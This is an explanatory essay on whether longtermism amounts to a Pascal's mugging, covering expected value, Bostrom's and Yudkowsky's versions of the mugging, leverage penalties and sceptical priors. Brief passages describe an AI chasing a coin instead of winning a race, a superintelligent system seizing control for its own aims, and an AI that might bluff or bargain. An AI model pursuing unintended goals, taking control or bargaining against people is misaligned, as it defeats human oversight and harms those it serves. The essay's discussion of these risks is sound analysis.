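# Is longtermism a Pascal's mugging, and does it depend on transformative AI arriving soon?

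## What longtermism claims and how expected value supports it

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. It is found mainly in academic philosophy and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, contrast it with familiar calls for long-term thinking about climate change or poverty, which usually concern the next few decades or perhaps the next century. Longtermists want people to consider how their choices will affect the world thousands or even millions of years from now. In practice, most of them argue for more work on preventing human extinction and other permanent disasters, and many give top priority to the danger from advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

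Critics object that longtermism works like a Pascal's mugging, a philosophical puzzle in which a tiny probability of a vast payoff makes an absurd choice look right. Defenders often reply that the probabilities aren't tiny, usually pointing to AI.

### Expected value

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) illustrates this with a lottery ticket that has a 1% chance of winning £300. Its expected value is 0.01 × £300 = £3, so the ticket is a good buy at £2 but not at £5. Expected value is used to rank options before anyone knows how they will turn out, and the £3 is not an amount the ticket could actually pay.

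The same calculation applies to saving lives. Suppose one programme will certainly save 10 people, while another has a 1% chance of saving 2,000 and a 99% chance of saving no one. The expected values are 10 and 20 lives saved, so the rule favours the second programme even though it will probably achieve nothing. If that programme instead had a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving two million people, its expected value would still be 20. The formula sets no minimum probability, so a large enough payoff can make up for any reduction in the odds short of zero.

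### Strong longtermism, as a claim about value and as a claim about duty

Philosophers argue most over strong longtermism, the thesis that effects on the far future matter most in today's most important decisions. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) state it more exactly as two claims about the most important decision situations that people now face. First, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future. Second, every option that is near-best overall does much more good in the far future than in the near future. They define the far future as starting about 100 years after the decision.

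Greaves and MacAskill restrict the thesis to the most important decisions, such as how a society or philanthropist should spend money that could go to any cause, or which career a person should choose. It doesn't need to hold for everyday choices like what to have for breakfast. They claim that the far-future good we can achieve is many times larger than the near-term good, not that the near-term good is small in absolute terms. They judge a decision by the information available at the time, so someone who pays for asteroid detection has not made a mistake if no asteroid arrives.

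The claim so far is about value, meaning which options are better. Greaves and MacAskill separate it from a claim about what one ought to do, because many moral theories allow people to do less than the best. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley illustrate the difference with a child at a shallow pond. Wading in to fetch her football might have the best overall effects, yet most people would not call it a duty. If she is drowning, wading in is plainly a duty, because much more is at stake relative to the sacrifice of getting one's clothes wet.

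Greaves and MacAskill turn that thought into a principle that links the value claim to a duty. One ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor and no serious moral prohibition applies. They think decisions about where to give, or which career to enter, meet those conditions. A critic can accept the value claim and reject this principle, for instance by denying that tiny expected benefits to each of very many people can add up to a duty. The mugging objection applies to the value claim itself. If expected value gives the wrong answers when probabilities are very small, the value claim loses its support, and so does this argument for the duty.

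### The standard argument

Stripped down, the argument for the value claim goes like this:

1. The future may be very large. If humanity survives, the people still to come could vastly outnumber everyone alive now.
2. Future people count equally. Suffering and happiness matter no less for happening later.
3. Some things that people can do now change the odds of outcomes that would last for an extremely long time.
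4. So those acts have the greatest expected value of anything people can do now, and nearly all of that value lies in the far future.

Step 4 also assumes that expected value is the right way to rank options. Greaves and MacAskill find that the argument still holds when they relax several of their other assumptions, but they single out the treatment of very small probabilities as a controversial assumption the argument may need. Philosophers debate this point as the problem of fanaticism, the view that any chance of a large enough benefit, however small the chance, is better than a sure benefit.

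On premise 1, Greaves and MacAskill work with expected totals that run from 10¹⁴ future lives (a hundred trillion) up to 10²⁴.

Premise 2 rules out what economists call pure time preference, which means giving a benefit less weight merely because it comes later. This is compatible with discounting money, because a pound in ten years is worth less than a pound today if people will be richer by then. But pain doesn't hurt less because it happens later. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley consider a choice between saving one person from torture ten years from now and saving two people from torture a hundred years from now, with no other consequences. They think it is clear that one should save the two.

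Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest rate of pure time preference would defeat their argument. At 1% a year, a life a thousand years away counts for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today. They describe a zero rate as close to a consensus among moral philosophers, but only 38% of the specialist economists in the survey they cite agreed with it.

### Persistent states

An obvious objection to premise 3 is that a decision's effects fade. They mix with everything else that happens, and after a few centuries nobody could say whether the decision left the world better or worse. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis and accept that it holds for some decisions. To show that it doesn't hold for all of them, they appeal to persistent states.

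Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley picture a golf ball that gusts of wind push around a putting green. While it rolls, where it was a minute ago hardly matters, but once it drops into a hole, it stays there. A persistent state is like the hole, in that once the world enters it, the world will probably stay there for an extremely long time. Suppose that at least two such states exist, that one is much better than the other, that the world has not yet settled into either but might do so before long, and that someone can now shift the odds between them. Then the effects of shifting the odds don't fade with time, because whichever state the world enters will probably persist.

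Extinction is the clearest example of a persistent state, since humanity is very unlikely to evolve again. Survival is also persistent, but less so. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney 2023) uses the broader term "existential catastrophe", which covers premature human extinction and any other irreversible outcome that is comparably bad.

Greaves and MacAskill describe two ways in which artificial superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains, could lock in the course of history. A system might take control to pursue its own aims. Or an authoritarian government might reach superintelligence first, use it to crush every rival, and hand power to an AI successor with the same ideology. Software can copy itself indefinitely, so a regime that runs on it would not weaken as its rulers aged and died. People who hold a person-affecting view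 think an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, so they may not count the unborn as a loss if humanity dies out. The argument about AI still applies to them, because either of these futures might contain an enormous population living badly.

Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. *Loss of control*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a small-scale example of alignment failing. Developers trained an AI to win a simple video-game race in which a shiny coin always lay along the route. When the coin later appeared off the shortest path, the AI kept veering towards it and sometimes lost.

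Transformative AI is a lower threshold than superintelligence. Karnofsky's *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. This is a higher bar than people tend to assume, and AI that only reshaped several industries would fall well short of it. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. They changed far more after the industrial revolution than they did with the Black Death or either world war.

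The weakest part of premise 3 is the claim that anyone can tell which actions would improve the far future. Greaves and MacAskill raise the case of would-be longtermists in the Middle Ages, who would probably have overlooked the benefits of science and might have backed the spread of Christianity by force. People today may be just as badly placed. Greaves and MacAskill reply that one can only act on present evidence, and that work on making AI safer is surely more likely to make it safer than more dangerous. The first point seems right as a claim about rational choice. The second is an uncertain factual claim, and they list not knowing enough about the far future among the weakest points in their case.

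### What the far future has to beat

The claim that longtermist projects do the *most* good requires a comparison with the most good that can be done soon, which Greaves and Tarsney call the neartermist benchmark. Greaves and MacAskill set it at 0.025 lives saved per $100, from a 2020 estimate that insecticide-treated bednets against malaria save a life for about $4,000. A more recent estimate is similar. In May 2026 the charity evaluator GiveWell approved $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) estimates that they will avert 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 per life, or 0.024 lives per $100.

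Greaves and MacAskill compare this with an estimate for AI. They assign at least a 0.1% chance to an AI-driven existential catastrophe in the coming century, and suppose that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Multiplying the two gives a reduction in risk of 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. Each $100 buys one ten-millionth of that, a reduction of one in a trillion. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, each $100 therefore saves 100 lives in expectation, which is 4,000 times the benchmark.

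They admit that no hard quantitative evidence supports the AI figures. GiveWell can check its bednet assumptions against household surveys, but there is no similar record of averted AI catastrophes. The comparison still leaves a great deal of room for error. With 10¹⁴ lives at stake, spending $1 billion on reducing AI risk matches spending it on bednets if it lowers the risk by just 1 in 400 million. With 10²⁴ lives, 1 in 4 quintillion is enough. Defenders can take this margin as a sign of robustness, but it also worries critics, because a method that still favors the spending at such tiny probabilities hardly seems to depend on whether the spending works.

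The standard argument supports a narrower conclusion than longtermist rhetoric sometimes suggests. Greaves and Tarsney point out that it supports only more spending at the current margin, on a short list of risks from technology, by a few kinds of decision-maker. Even if that argument is right, extra spending might no longer be justified once the world devotes, say, 2% of its income to those risks. Greaves and MacAskill call the neglect of these problems crucial to their argument and say they aren't sure that strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects.

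### Two questions, and why they are linked

The mugging objection is that the argument relies on probabilities too small to act on. This objection concerns how to make decisions, so someone could agree with every estimate above and still think that nobody should act on a 1 in 4 quintillion chance, however much is at stake.

Whether longtermism's practical conclusions rely on transformative AI being likely within the next few decades is mostly a forecasting question. Someone happy to act on small probabilities could still want to know whether money should go to AI safety, pandemic preparedness or a fund for later use.

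The two questions are connected because the usual answer to the mugging objection relies on an estimate of AI risk. Greaves and MacAskill answer that the chance of $1 billion averting an AI catastrophe, 1 in 100,000, is well above the one-in-a-million risks that people sensibly guard against with seat belts and cycle helmets. Their other examples could not support that reply. By their deliberately cautious figures for pandemics, spending $1 billion on health systems lowers the risk of extinction this century by about 1 in 550 million. For asteroids, spending $1.2 billion on further detection lowers it by roughly 1 in 300 billion. Without AI, the probabilities are thousands or millions of times smaller, and the objection has much more force in that range.

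A high risk of catastrophe doesn't rule out AI safety being a Pascal's mugging, though people often argue in conversation that it does. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, an April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a disaster can be very likely while any given person's chance of preventing it is minute. A high risk answers the mugging objection only if the people deciding can do something about it.

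The date of arrival matters because AI can cause a catastrophe in the coming century only if someone builds it in that time. Greaves and MacAskill base their 0.1% partly on a survey of 352 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 5% existential risk from the development of human-level machine intelligence. Converting that into a risk for the coming century means multiplying it by the probability that such AI arrives within the century. If the 5% is right, a 2% chance of arrival is enough to give 0.1%.

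Organizations also prioritized AI without confident forecasts that transformative systems would arrive soon. Open Philanthropy made AI a major focus in 2016, when, according to Muehlhauser, it put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at at least 10%. 80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since that year, and only later came to expect powerful systems sooner.

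## What makes something a Pascal's mugging

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term in October 2007, in a blog post called *Pascal's Mugging*. In the post, a stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for numbers too large to write out. 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) 7.6 trillion layers high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still. The stranger is almost certainly lying. But even if the chance that he isn't has as many zeros after the decimal point as the Bible has letters, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths gives a total that outweighs every other consideration, so expected value favours paying him.

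Yudkowsky was worried about how an AI might reason. One standard way to express Occam's razor mathematically is to halve a hypothesis's starting probability for every extra bit (a one or a zero) needed to describe it. This penalty can be too small to offset the stakes, because the number of people in a story can grow far faster than the story's length. His 2013 follow-up, *Pascal's Muggle*, works through a stranger's offer to save lives. If the stranger promises to save a googol lives (10¹⁰⁰), one can reply that his whole story, including the other universe, would take more than 332 bits to describe. Halving a probability 332 times reduces it to about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, so the offer is worth no more than about one life. If he promises to save a googolplex (a 1 followed by a googol zeros), the same reply works only if the story takes around a googol bits to describe. It takes far fewer, since a googolplex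 can be defined in one line. A person would dismiss the stranger, but an AI that followed the calculation literally would pay him, and in 2007 Yudkowsky had no satisfactory account of why it shouldn't.

### Bostrom's numbers

Two years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) retold the problem in *Pascal's mugging* as a dialogue between the mathematician Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger instead offers to return tomorrow with more money if Pascal hands over his wallet, which holds 10 livres. Pascal gives him a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping his word, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal still refuses, because he finds larger promises less believable. He thinks a man who might conceivably return with 100 livres is much less likely to return with 20,000.

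The mugger then says that he has magical powers and can grant any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance of that at 1 in a quadrillion, and the chance that the mugger would also use the powers to keep any promise, however extravagant, at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). Pascal values the contents of his wallet at one happy day. He also thinks that twice as many happy days are always twice as good, without limit. The mugger offers him an extra 1,000 quadrillion happy days (10¹⁸), and the sum is:

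10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days

This is the mugger's "surplus of nearly 100". Pascal can't find a flaw in the arithmetic and hands over the wallet.

Naming a lower probability would not have helped Pascal. If he had said 1 in 10³⁰, the mugger would have offered 10³² days, and the surplus would again have been 99. For any probability *p* above zero, an offer of more than 1/*p* days is worth more than the wallet, and someone who can promise any finite amount can always make such an offer. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, a sequel to the dialogue, Russell (2022) imagines a gang that asks each victim for a probability and then promises a reward large enough to make the offer worth accepting at that probability.

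If Pascal made a mistake, it was agreeing to one probability for every possible promise. When the mugger was promising livres, Pascal's confidence fell as the promise grew. If he had kept his probability of receiving *N* days below 1 in *N* for every *N*, no offer could have tempted him. Some writers defend roughly this kind of rule, called a leverage penalty, but the googolplex example shows that a preference for simple hypotheses does not produce such a penalty.

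Russell also considers whether Pascal could protect himself by allowing for his own mistakes. Suppose half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest, half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and Pascal cannot tell them apart. Whatever his impression of a particular mugger, he should use the average, which is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. That halves the value of Bostrom's offer, to about 50 days, and Pascal should still take it. A mugger whom Pascal puts at 10⁻²⁰ also has to promise 10,000 times as much to tempt him as one he puts at 10⁻¹⁶, so, judged by the average, the mugger who seems less honest makes the better offer.

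### Which features matter

The story depends on both a tiny probability and a vast but finite payoff. A modest payoff at such a low probability would have almost no expected value, and giving up the wallet wouldn't seem absurd if the probability were decent.

As with AI risk, the relevant probability is the chance of making a difference. In an example from *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, an April 2026 discussion on the EA Forum, God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger says he can fix the toss in exchange for your wallet. The 50% risk of hell is no reason to pay him.

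A third feature, which ordinary long shots lack, is that the payoff can outgrow any doubt. This is why the mugger is so hard to answer. A lottery has a fixed jackpot, so anyone who learns that the odds are a thousand times worse than advertised has a good reason not to buy a ticket. But if Pascal learns that the mugger is a thousand times less trustworthy than he looks, the mugger can promise him a thousand times more.

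Pascal also has no independent evidence, only the mugger's word, pale face and black clothes. The arithmetic is the same wherever the 10⁻¹⁶ comes from, but much of the absurdity seems due to this lack of evidence. In a comment on Gregory Lewis's EA Forum post *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a reader named Richard proposes making the lack of evidence part of the definition. He would call a probability Pascalian if it is more or less made up and could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, but not if good statistical models support it, even if it is one in a trillion. Lewis shares the intuition but would rather lower a poorly supported estimate, perhaps by a lot, and then take the result at face value.

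The easiest feature to remove is the mugger, who gains if Pascal pays. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky regrets not making clear that the problem was general. Remote possibilities would dominate the choices of an AI that weighed every describable hypothesis, even if nobody threatened it. A mugger does give Pascal an extra reason for suspicion, because he has an obvious motive to lie.

### Three things it resembles

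In the original argument, Pascal's wager, the historical Pascal urged people to live as believers because heaven offers an infinite reward. The infinite reward makes the wager look overwhelming but also easier to resist. Any chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value, so the possibility of a god who admits only atheists to heaven is an equally strong argument for atheism. *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging*, a LessWrong post from October 2025, cites the philosopher Alan Hájek for the related problem that resolving to believe in God only if your lottery ticket wins also has infinite expected value, since a billionth of infinity is still infinity. Finite payoffs don't cancel out in this way. If one mugger is very slightly more believable than another who promises the opposite, a large enough payoff makes that difference decisive. For this reason, Bostrom's mugger assures Pascal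 that his powers are "strictly finite."

The St Petersburg game also has an infinite expected value, though every possible prize is finite. In the version in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), the pot starts at $2 and doubles each time a fair coin lands heads, and the game ends at the first tails. The player has a 1/2 chance of winning $2, a 1/4 chance of $4, a 1/8 chance of $8, and so on. Each of these infinitely many possibilities adds $1 to the expected value, so someone who cares only about expected money should pay any price to play, even though they are certain to win a finite amount. In this game, everyone knows the odds exactly and nobody's honesty is in doubt. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, distinguishes the two puzzles, calling expected value reasoning "less plausible" in cases like the mugging and "intolerably paradoxical" in the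 St Petersburg game.

Yudkowsky's version is closer to the St Petersburg game than Bostrom's is. Bostrom's Pascal faces one offer with a definite value of 99 days. Yudkowsky's AI has to sum over infinitely many hypotheses whose payoffs grow faster than their probabilities shrink, so the sum never converges. Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved a similar result for agents that consider every computable hypothesis. If a computer could calculate the value such an agent assigns to each outcome, and there is no limit to how good or bad the agent can consider an outcome, then its expected values don't converge.

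Ordinary precautions share only their small probabilities with Pascal's muggings. Lewis points out that jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, yet airlines repeatedly train pilots for it, and passengers are glad they do. The probability comes from long experience, and the payoff is the lives of the people on the plane. If engines became a million times more reliable, airlines could sensibly drop some of the training, and nobody would try to justify keeping it by claiming that a million times more lives were at stake on each flight.

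### Two definitions and four cases

People disagree about which long shots are absurd, so a sharper test for a mugging helps. One test is a cut-off, which counts any act as a mugging if its chance of making a difference is low enough. Another is structural, and depends on whether the payoff could be raised enough to outweigh any doubt and whether anything besides the claim itself supports the probability.

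| Case | Chance of making a difference | Cut-off at 1 in 10 billion | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying Bostrom's mugger | 1 in 10 quadrillion | Mugging | Mugging |
| Wearing a seat belt for one mile | 1 in a billion | Not a mugging | Not a mugging |
| One vote among 100 million | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | Not a mugging | Not a mugging |
| Asteroid detection, $1.2 billion | 1 in 300 billion | Mugging | Not a mugging |
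| Asteroid detection, $100 share | 1 in 3.6 quintillion | Mugging | Not a mugging |

The seat-belt figure comes from Greaves and MacAskill, who assume that a belt removes a third of the risk of a fatal accident. The voting figure uses Lewis's rule of thumb that the chance of casting the deciding vote is between 1/N and 10/N, where N is the number of voters, depending on how close the race is. Some people in the EA Forum discussion reject this approach to voting because every voter helps to keep democracy working, even when the margin is large. Their objection strengthens the case that voting isn't a mugging.

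The asteroid figures are a problem for a probability cut-off, because any cut-off strict enough to dismiss Bostrom's mugger also dismisses $100 spent on asteroid detection. Greaves and MacAskill start from a 1 in 150 million chance that an asteroid at least 10 kilometres across hits Earth in the next century. They assume that such an impact has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would cut that risk by 5%. Together, these figures give the whole $1.2 billion programme a 1 in 300 billion chance of preventing extinction. An average $100 of that spending therefore has about a 1 in 3.6 quintillion chance, some 360 times smaller than the chance Pascal gives the mugger of paying him.

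Whether a probability seems small enough to ignore also depends on how the risk is divided up. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, a reference entry on the term, notes that a 1 in 100 risk per century is the same as a 1 in 5.2 billion risk per minute, so people who ignore probabilities below a cut-off between the two could take the century's risk seriously but ignore the risk in every minute of it. Similarly, a seat belt's one-in-a-billion chance of benefit per mile adds up to about 1 in 2,000 over 500,000 miles of driving. Adding up doesn't always produce a large probability, though, since even the complete asteroid programme only reaches 1 in 300 billion.

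Structure gives a more sensible answer here, because the chance of an impact doesn't depend on what anybody says is at stake. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, simulated the paths of five million near-Earth objects over 150 years and found that three hit the planet. From this they estimate that an asteroid over 140 metres across strikes about once in 11,000 years. Seven of the eight estimates they list, going back to 1941, fall between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year. But most asteroids over 140 metres are far too small to threaten extinction, and estimates for those over a kilometre have varied more. Greaves and MacAskill's 1% and one-twentieth are also assumptions, not based on any record of past cases. Independent evidence is therefore a matter of degree, so a test based on it will also have borderline cases.

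### How small is small enough

Writers use "Pascal's mugging" in very different ways. Some reserve it for probabilities below about 1 in a trillion, with stakes that may exceed anything achievable in the reachable universe. Lewis thinks a probability of 1 in a million clearly doesn't qualify, while 1 in 10 billion "seems reasonably pascalian". *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging* finds little discussion of where to draw a principled line. It lists options including a threshold of about 1 in a billion, no threshold at all because there are only good and bad bets, and going by "vibes", which might rule out acting on any probability under 10% unless doing so feels as normal as wearing a seat belt.

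Yudkowsky uses the term more strictly than most of them. In *Pascal's Muggle* he complains that people now apply it whenever a high-stakes charity appeal makes them feel mugged, whether or not the odds are low, and he regrets having invented it. The EA Forum entry also calls it a mistake to use the term for high stakes alone. Yudkowsky doesn't think the 10¹⁸ days offered in Bostrom's dialogue are enough to cause the problem, since he would put the chance that a random stranger could deliver them below 1 in 10¹⁸. This is a fair objection to the number but a weaker one to the dialogue, because a mugger who can promise any finite amount could have promised more.

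Others use the term for almost any long shot that dominates an expected-value calculation. Greaves and MacAskill compare Bostrom's case to a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation but will almost certainly save nobody. This example has no mugger, and the payoff is fixed.

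The disagreement involves two problems that Gwern distinguishes in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*. The first is a flaw in how an agent forms its beliefs, and the second is what to do about unlikely events with very large payoffs. In Yudkowsky's strict usage, "Pascal's mugging" refers to the first problem, which longtermism avoids. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives is tiny compared with a googolplex, and nobody can raise it at will to overcome a sceptic. Longtermism still faces the second problem. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $100 on AI safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in a trillion, which is right at the edge of even the stricter cut-offs. That figure also depends on judgement far more than the asteroid counts do.

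## What changes when nobody is making the threat

Longtermists often answer the mugging comparison by pointing out that nobody is threatening us with an asteroid or a virus to get money. This matters because several good reasons for refusing Bostrom's mugger depend on his being a person who wants the victim's wallet.

### What the mugger contributes

The mugger's greatest advantage is that he chooses the payoff after hearing the odds. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's dialogue with a more careful Pascal, who compares this trick to a game of naming the higher number, which the second player always wins. He therefore refuses to give one probability for every promise and offers a schedule on which the chance of receiving *x* happy days is always below 1 in *x* million, so no promise is worth more than a millionth of a day. The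 mugger then introduces his Boss, who has arranged that whenever the mugger promises *x* days, 2ˣ silent colleagues promise the same. Their promises make the expected value grow without limit as *x* increases, even after Pascal gives the story about them a chance of one in 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal could draw up a steeper schedule, but the mugger could change the terms again.

With asteroids, pandemics or AI, the stakes don't rise to make up for a lower probability. If astronomers halve their estimate of the chance of an impact, the number of future lives doesn't double.

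The mugger would also tell the same story if it were false. A statement raises the probability of a claim only if people are more likely to make it when the claim is true, and a swindler has an obvious motive to make this one. Hiller and Hasan think the request for money is evidence against the mugger's story, since someone with unlimited powers would hardly need 10 livres. Suppose Pascal initially gives the story a probability of 1 in 10¹⁶, and a being with such powers is a hundred times less likely than a swindler to ask for a wallet. The request then lowers the probability to about 1 in 10¹⁸, and Bostrom's offer of 10¹⁸ days is worth no more than the wallet.

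Other observatories can check an astronomer's report that an asteroid is on a collision course, and death records show how many people past epidemics killed. Some of the evidence about AI can also be checked, since the experiment with the coin in the video game would have come out differently if training reliably produced the intended goal. But forecasts of an AI catastrophe depend much more on people's judgement than forecasts of asteroid impacts or epidemics do.

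Another drawback of paying the mugger is that anyone can then come back with the same story as often as they like, as a commenter points out under the LessWrong post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*. Tracking asteroids doesn't have this drawback, because it doesn't attract more asteroids.

A policy of refusing can remove the mugger's motive. The LessWrong post recommends this against Yudkowsky's original mugger, who threatens to kill people. If he knows that you ignore all threats, he gains nothing by making one. The policy works less well against Bostrom's mugger, who promises a reward. It would discourage swindlers, but Pascal would also lose the reward if an offer were ever genuine. Refusing to spend money on preventing an asteroid impact deters nothing, so one good reason for keeping one's money doesn't apply when there is no adversary.

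Asteroids and natural pandemics involve none of the mugger's four contributions. Engineered pandemics and AI could involve a real adversary, because a terrorist group might make demands and an AI system with its own aims might bluff or bargain. But funding vaccines or alignment research doesn't pay either of them, and it weakens their position if it succeeds.

### The leverage penalty

Other replies to the mugger don't depend on his motives. They are arguments that his offer was never worth much, and if they succeed, they might also defeat the case for longtermist projects.

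Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* sets out an argument from the economist Robin Hanson. If one person decides the fate of *N* others, very few people can be in that person's position. So before looking at any evidence, you should give yourself only about a 1 in *N* chance of being in it. Multiplying that chance by *N* lives gives an expected value of about one life, however large *N* is, so the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer.

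Yudkowsky objects that such a rule can override very strong evidence. He imagines a mugger who promises to save a googolplex lives and then tears open the sky to prove his powers. The victim still refuses, because no evidence a human brain could take in would outweigh odds of a googolplex to one against. A colleague then finds simple equations that perfectly explain dark energy. The victim has to reject those as well, because they imply that our descendants could create a googolplex people, which would give today's humans far too much influence under the rule.

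Yudkowsky also describes a partial repair. If the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest, seeing it raises the probability that the mugger is honest from 1/*N* to a billion/*N*. Paying five dollars then saves a billion lives in expectation, whatever *N* is. The victim pays while remaining almost certain that the mugger is lying, which Yudkowsky finds suspicious. Still, in 2013 he knew of no better candidate than a leverage penalty combined with the usual complexity penalty.

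He tests the penalty on longtermism himself. Suppose the reachable universe could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that its fate depends on the roughly 100 billion humans who have lived so far. The prior probability of being one of those humans is around 1 in 10⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes only about 226 bits of evidence, as much as correctly predicting 226 coin tosses. If the world is roughly as it appears, looking around a room on Earth easily supplies that much. With Greaves and MacAskill's 10²⁴ future lives, the same reasoning requires only about 43 bits.

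So the leverage penalty stops the mugger without stopping longtermism. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the EA Forum, argues more generally that penalising large payoffs in advance still leaves room for some long-shot gambles, because evidence can overcome the penalty. But the evidence that we live early in history is much stronger than the evidence that any particular donation will affect what comes later. In Yudkowsky's calculation, most of the improbability lies in being an early human at all, but a donor also needs to know whether the donation will have an effect. Yudkowsky warns that applying these lessons to actual charities is probably a bad idea.

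### A sceptical prior

Karnofsky's reply deals more directly with whether a donation does any good. In GiveWell's *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)* (2011), he argued that a donor should treat an estimate as a noisy measurement and average it with what experience suggests about similar projects. A new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars scores higher than an old one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75, but most people would trust the old one more. The website BeerAdvocate handled this by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the site's average, to every beer. That formula would give the new restaurant 3.97 and the old one 4.70.

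For the mugger, Karnofsky assumes that the values of possible actions follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone then estimates the value of an action at *X*, but so roughly that the error has a standard deviation of *X* too. Weighting the prior and the estimate by the inverse of their variances gives:

adjusted value = (*X* × 1/*X*²) ÷ (1 + 1/*X*²) = *X*/(*X*² + 1)

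An estimate of 1 becomes 0.5, 10 becomes about 0.1, and 1,000 becomes about 0.001, so the mugger's offer is worth less as he promises more.

In his post *Error Adjusted Expected Value* (2011), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell welcomed this result. He had long doubted that a rough guess about the danger from some futuristic technology should count for as much as a well-established probability of an asteroid impact. On Karnofsky's model it doesn't, because the asteroid figure has a much smaller error.

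But the model's prior is extremely confident. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a 2013 reply on LessWrong, points out that a value ten standard deviations from the mean gets about 10⁻²² of the probability density at the centre. A donor with that prior would dismiss nearly any evidence that an outstanding project exists, and the reply argues that priors this extreme would have led to false predictions in the past. The shrinkage also depends on the error growing with the estimate. If the error stayed at 1, an estimate of 10 would fall only to 5.

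Karnofsky says that his approach also works with a log-normal distribution, in which values differ by multiples, so a few projects can be hundreds of times better than most. The adjustment is then smaller. Suppose that comparable projects are, on average, as good as bednets, with a standard deviation of a factor of 10, and that the error in the estimate for AI safety spending has a standard deviation of a factor of 100. The estimate that this spending does 4,000 times as much good as bednets then falls to about 5 times. If comparable projects are on average only a tenth as good as bednets, it falls to about 0.8 times, so bednets do more good.

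A sceptical prior can therefore reverse the ranking even if nobody ignores small probabilities. The result depends on which projects count as comparable, which Karnofsky concedes is debatable. It isn't obvious whether AI safety should be compared with health charities or with attempts to make other new technologies safe.

Karnofsky also reports that the more GiveWell digs into a cost-effectiveness estimate, the more unwarranted optimism it finds. Estimates can differ widely even when the evidence is relatively good, as it is for asteroids. The 2013 reply estimated that about $100 million of past spending had dealt with a one-in-a-million risk of extinction per century. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for further detection are 3.6 million times less favourable per dollar. Some of that gap may reflect progress, since the reply expected later programmes to achieve less. But the reply also assumed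 that every impact as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs would cause human extinction, whereas Greaves and MacAskill put the chance at 1%.

### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan offer a different solution, modelled on the objection to Pascal's wager that there may be many gods. A stranger suggests to Pascal that if he keeps his wallet, someone else in the alley might give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days for refusing the mugger. This is outlandish, but Pascal sees no reason to think it less likely than the mugger keeping his word. The mugger had drawn his attention to only one of these remote possibilities, and once Pascal counts both, they cancel out.

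Yudkowsky rejects this sort of answer because nothing guarantees that the two probabilities are exactly equal. Hiller and Hasan accept that one possibility may be more likely than the other, but reply that Pascal has to go by his own evidence, which gives him no reason to favour either. This seems a fair answer when the evidence really is balanced, but it fails if he has even a slight reason to trust the mugger more.

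Under their rule, improbability alone isn't a reason to ignore a possibility. A single car journey has a slight chance of making the world worse through its emissions, and a smaller chance of making it better. Those chances aren't symmetrical, so the driver should count the difference.

Asteroid detection passes this test easily. Its benefits would cancel out only if finding an asteroid were as likely to cause extinction as to prevent it. AI is less straightforward. *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, a post on the programmer Bram Cohen's blog, objects that equally plausible stories point in opposite directions. Perhaps AI will bring about a utopia, so we should build it as fast as possible, or perhaps safety research can delay disaster by decades.

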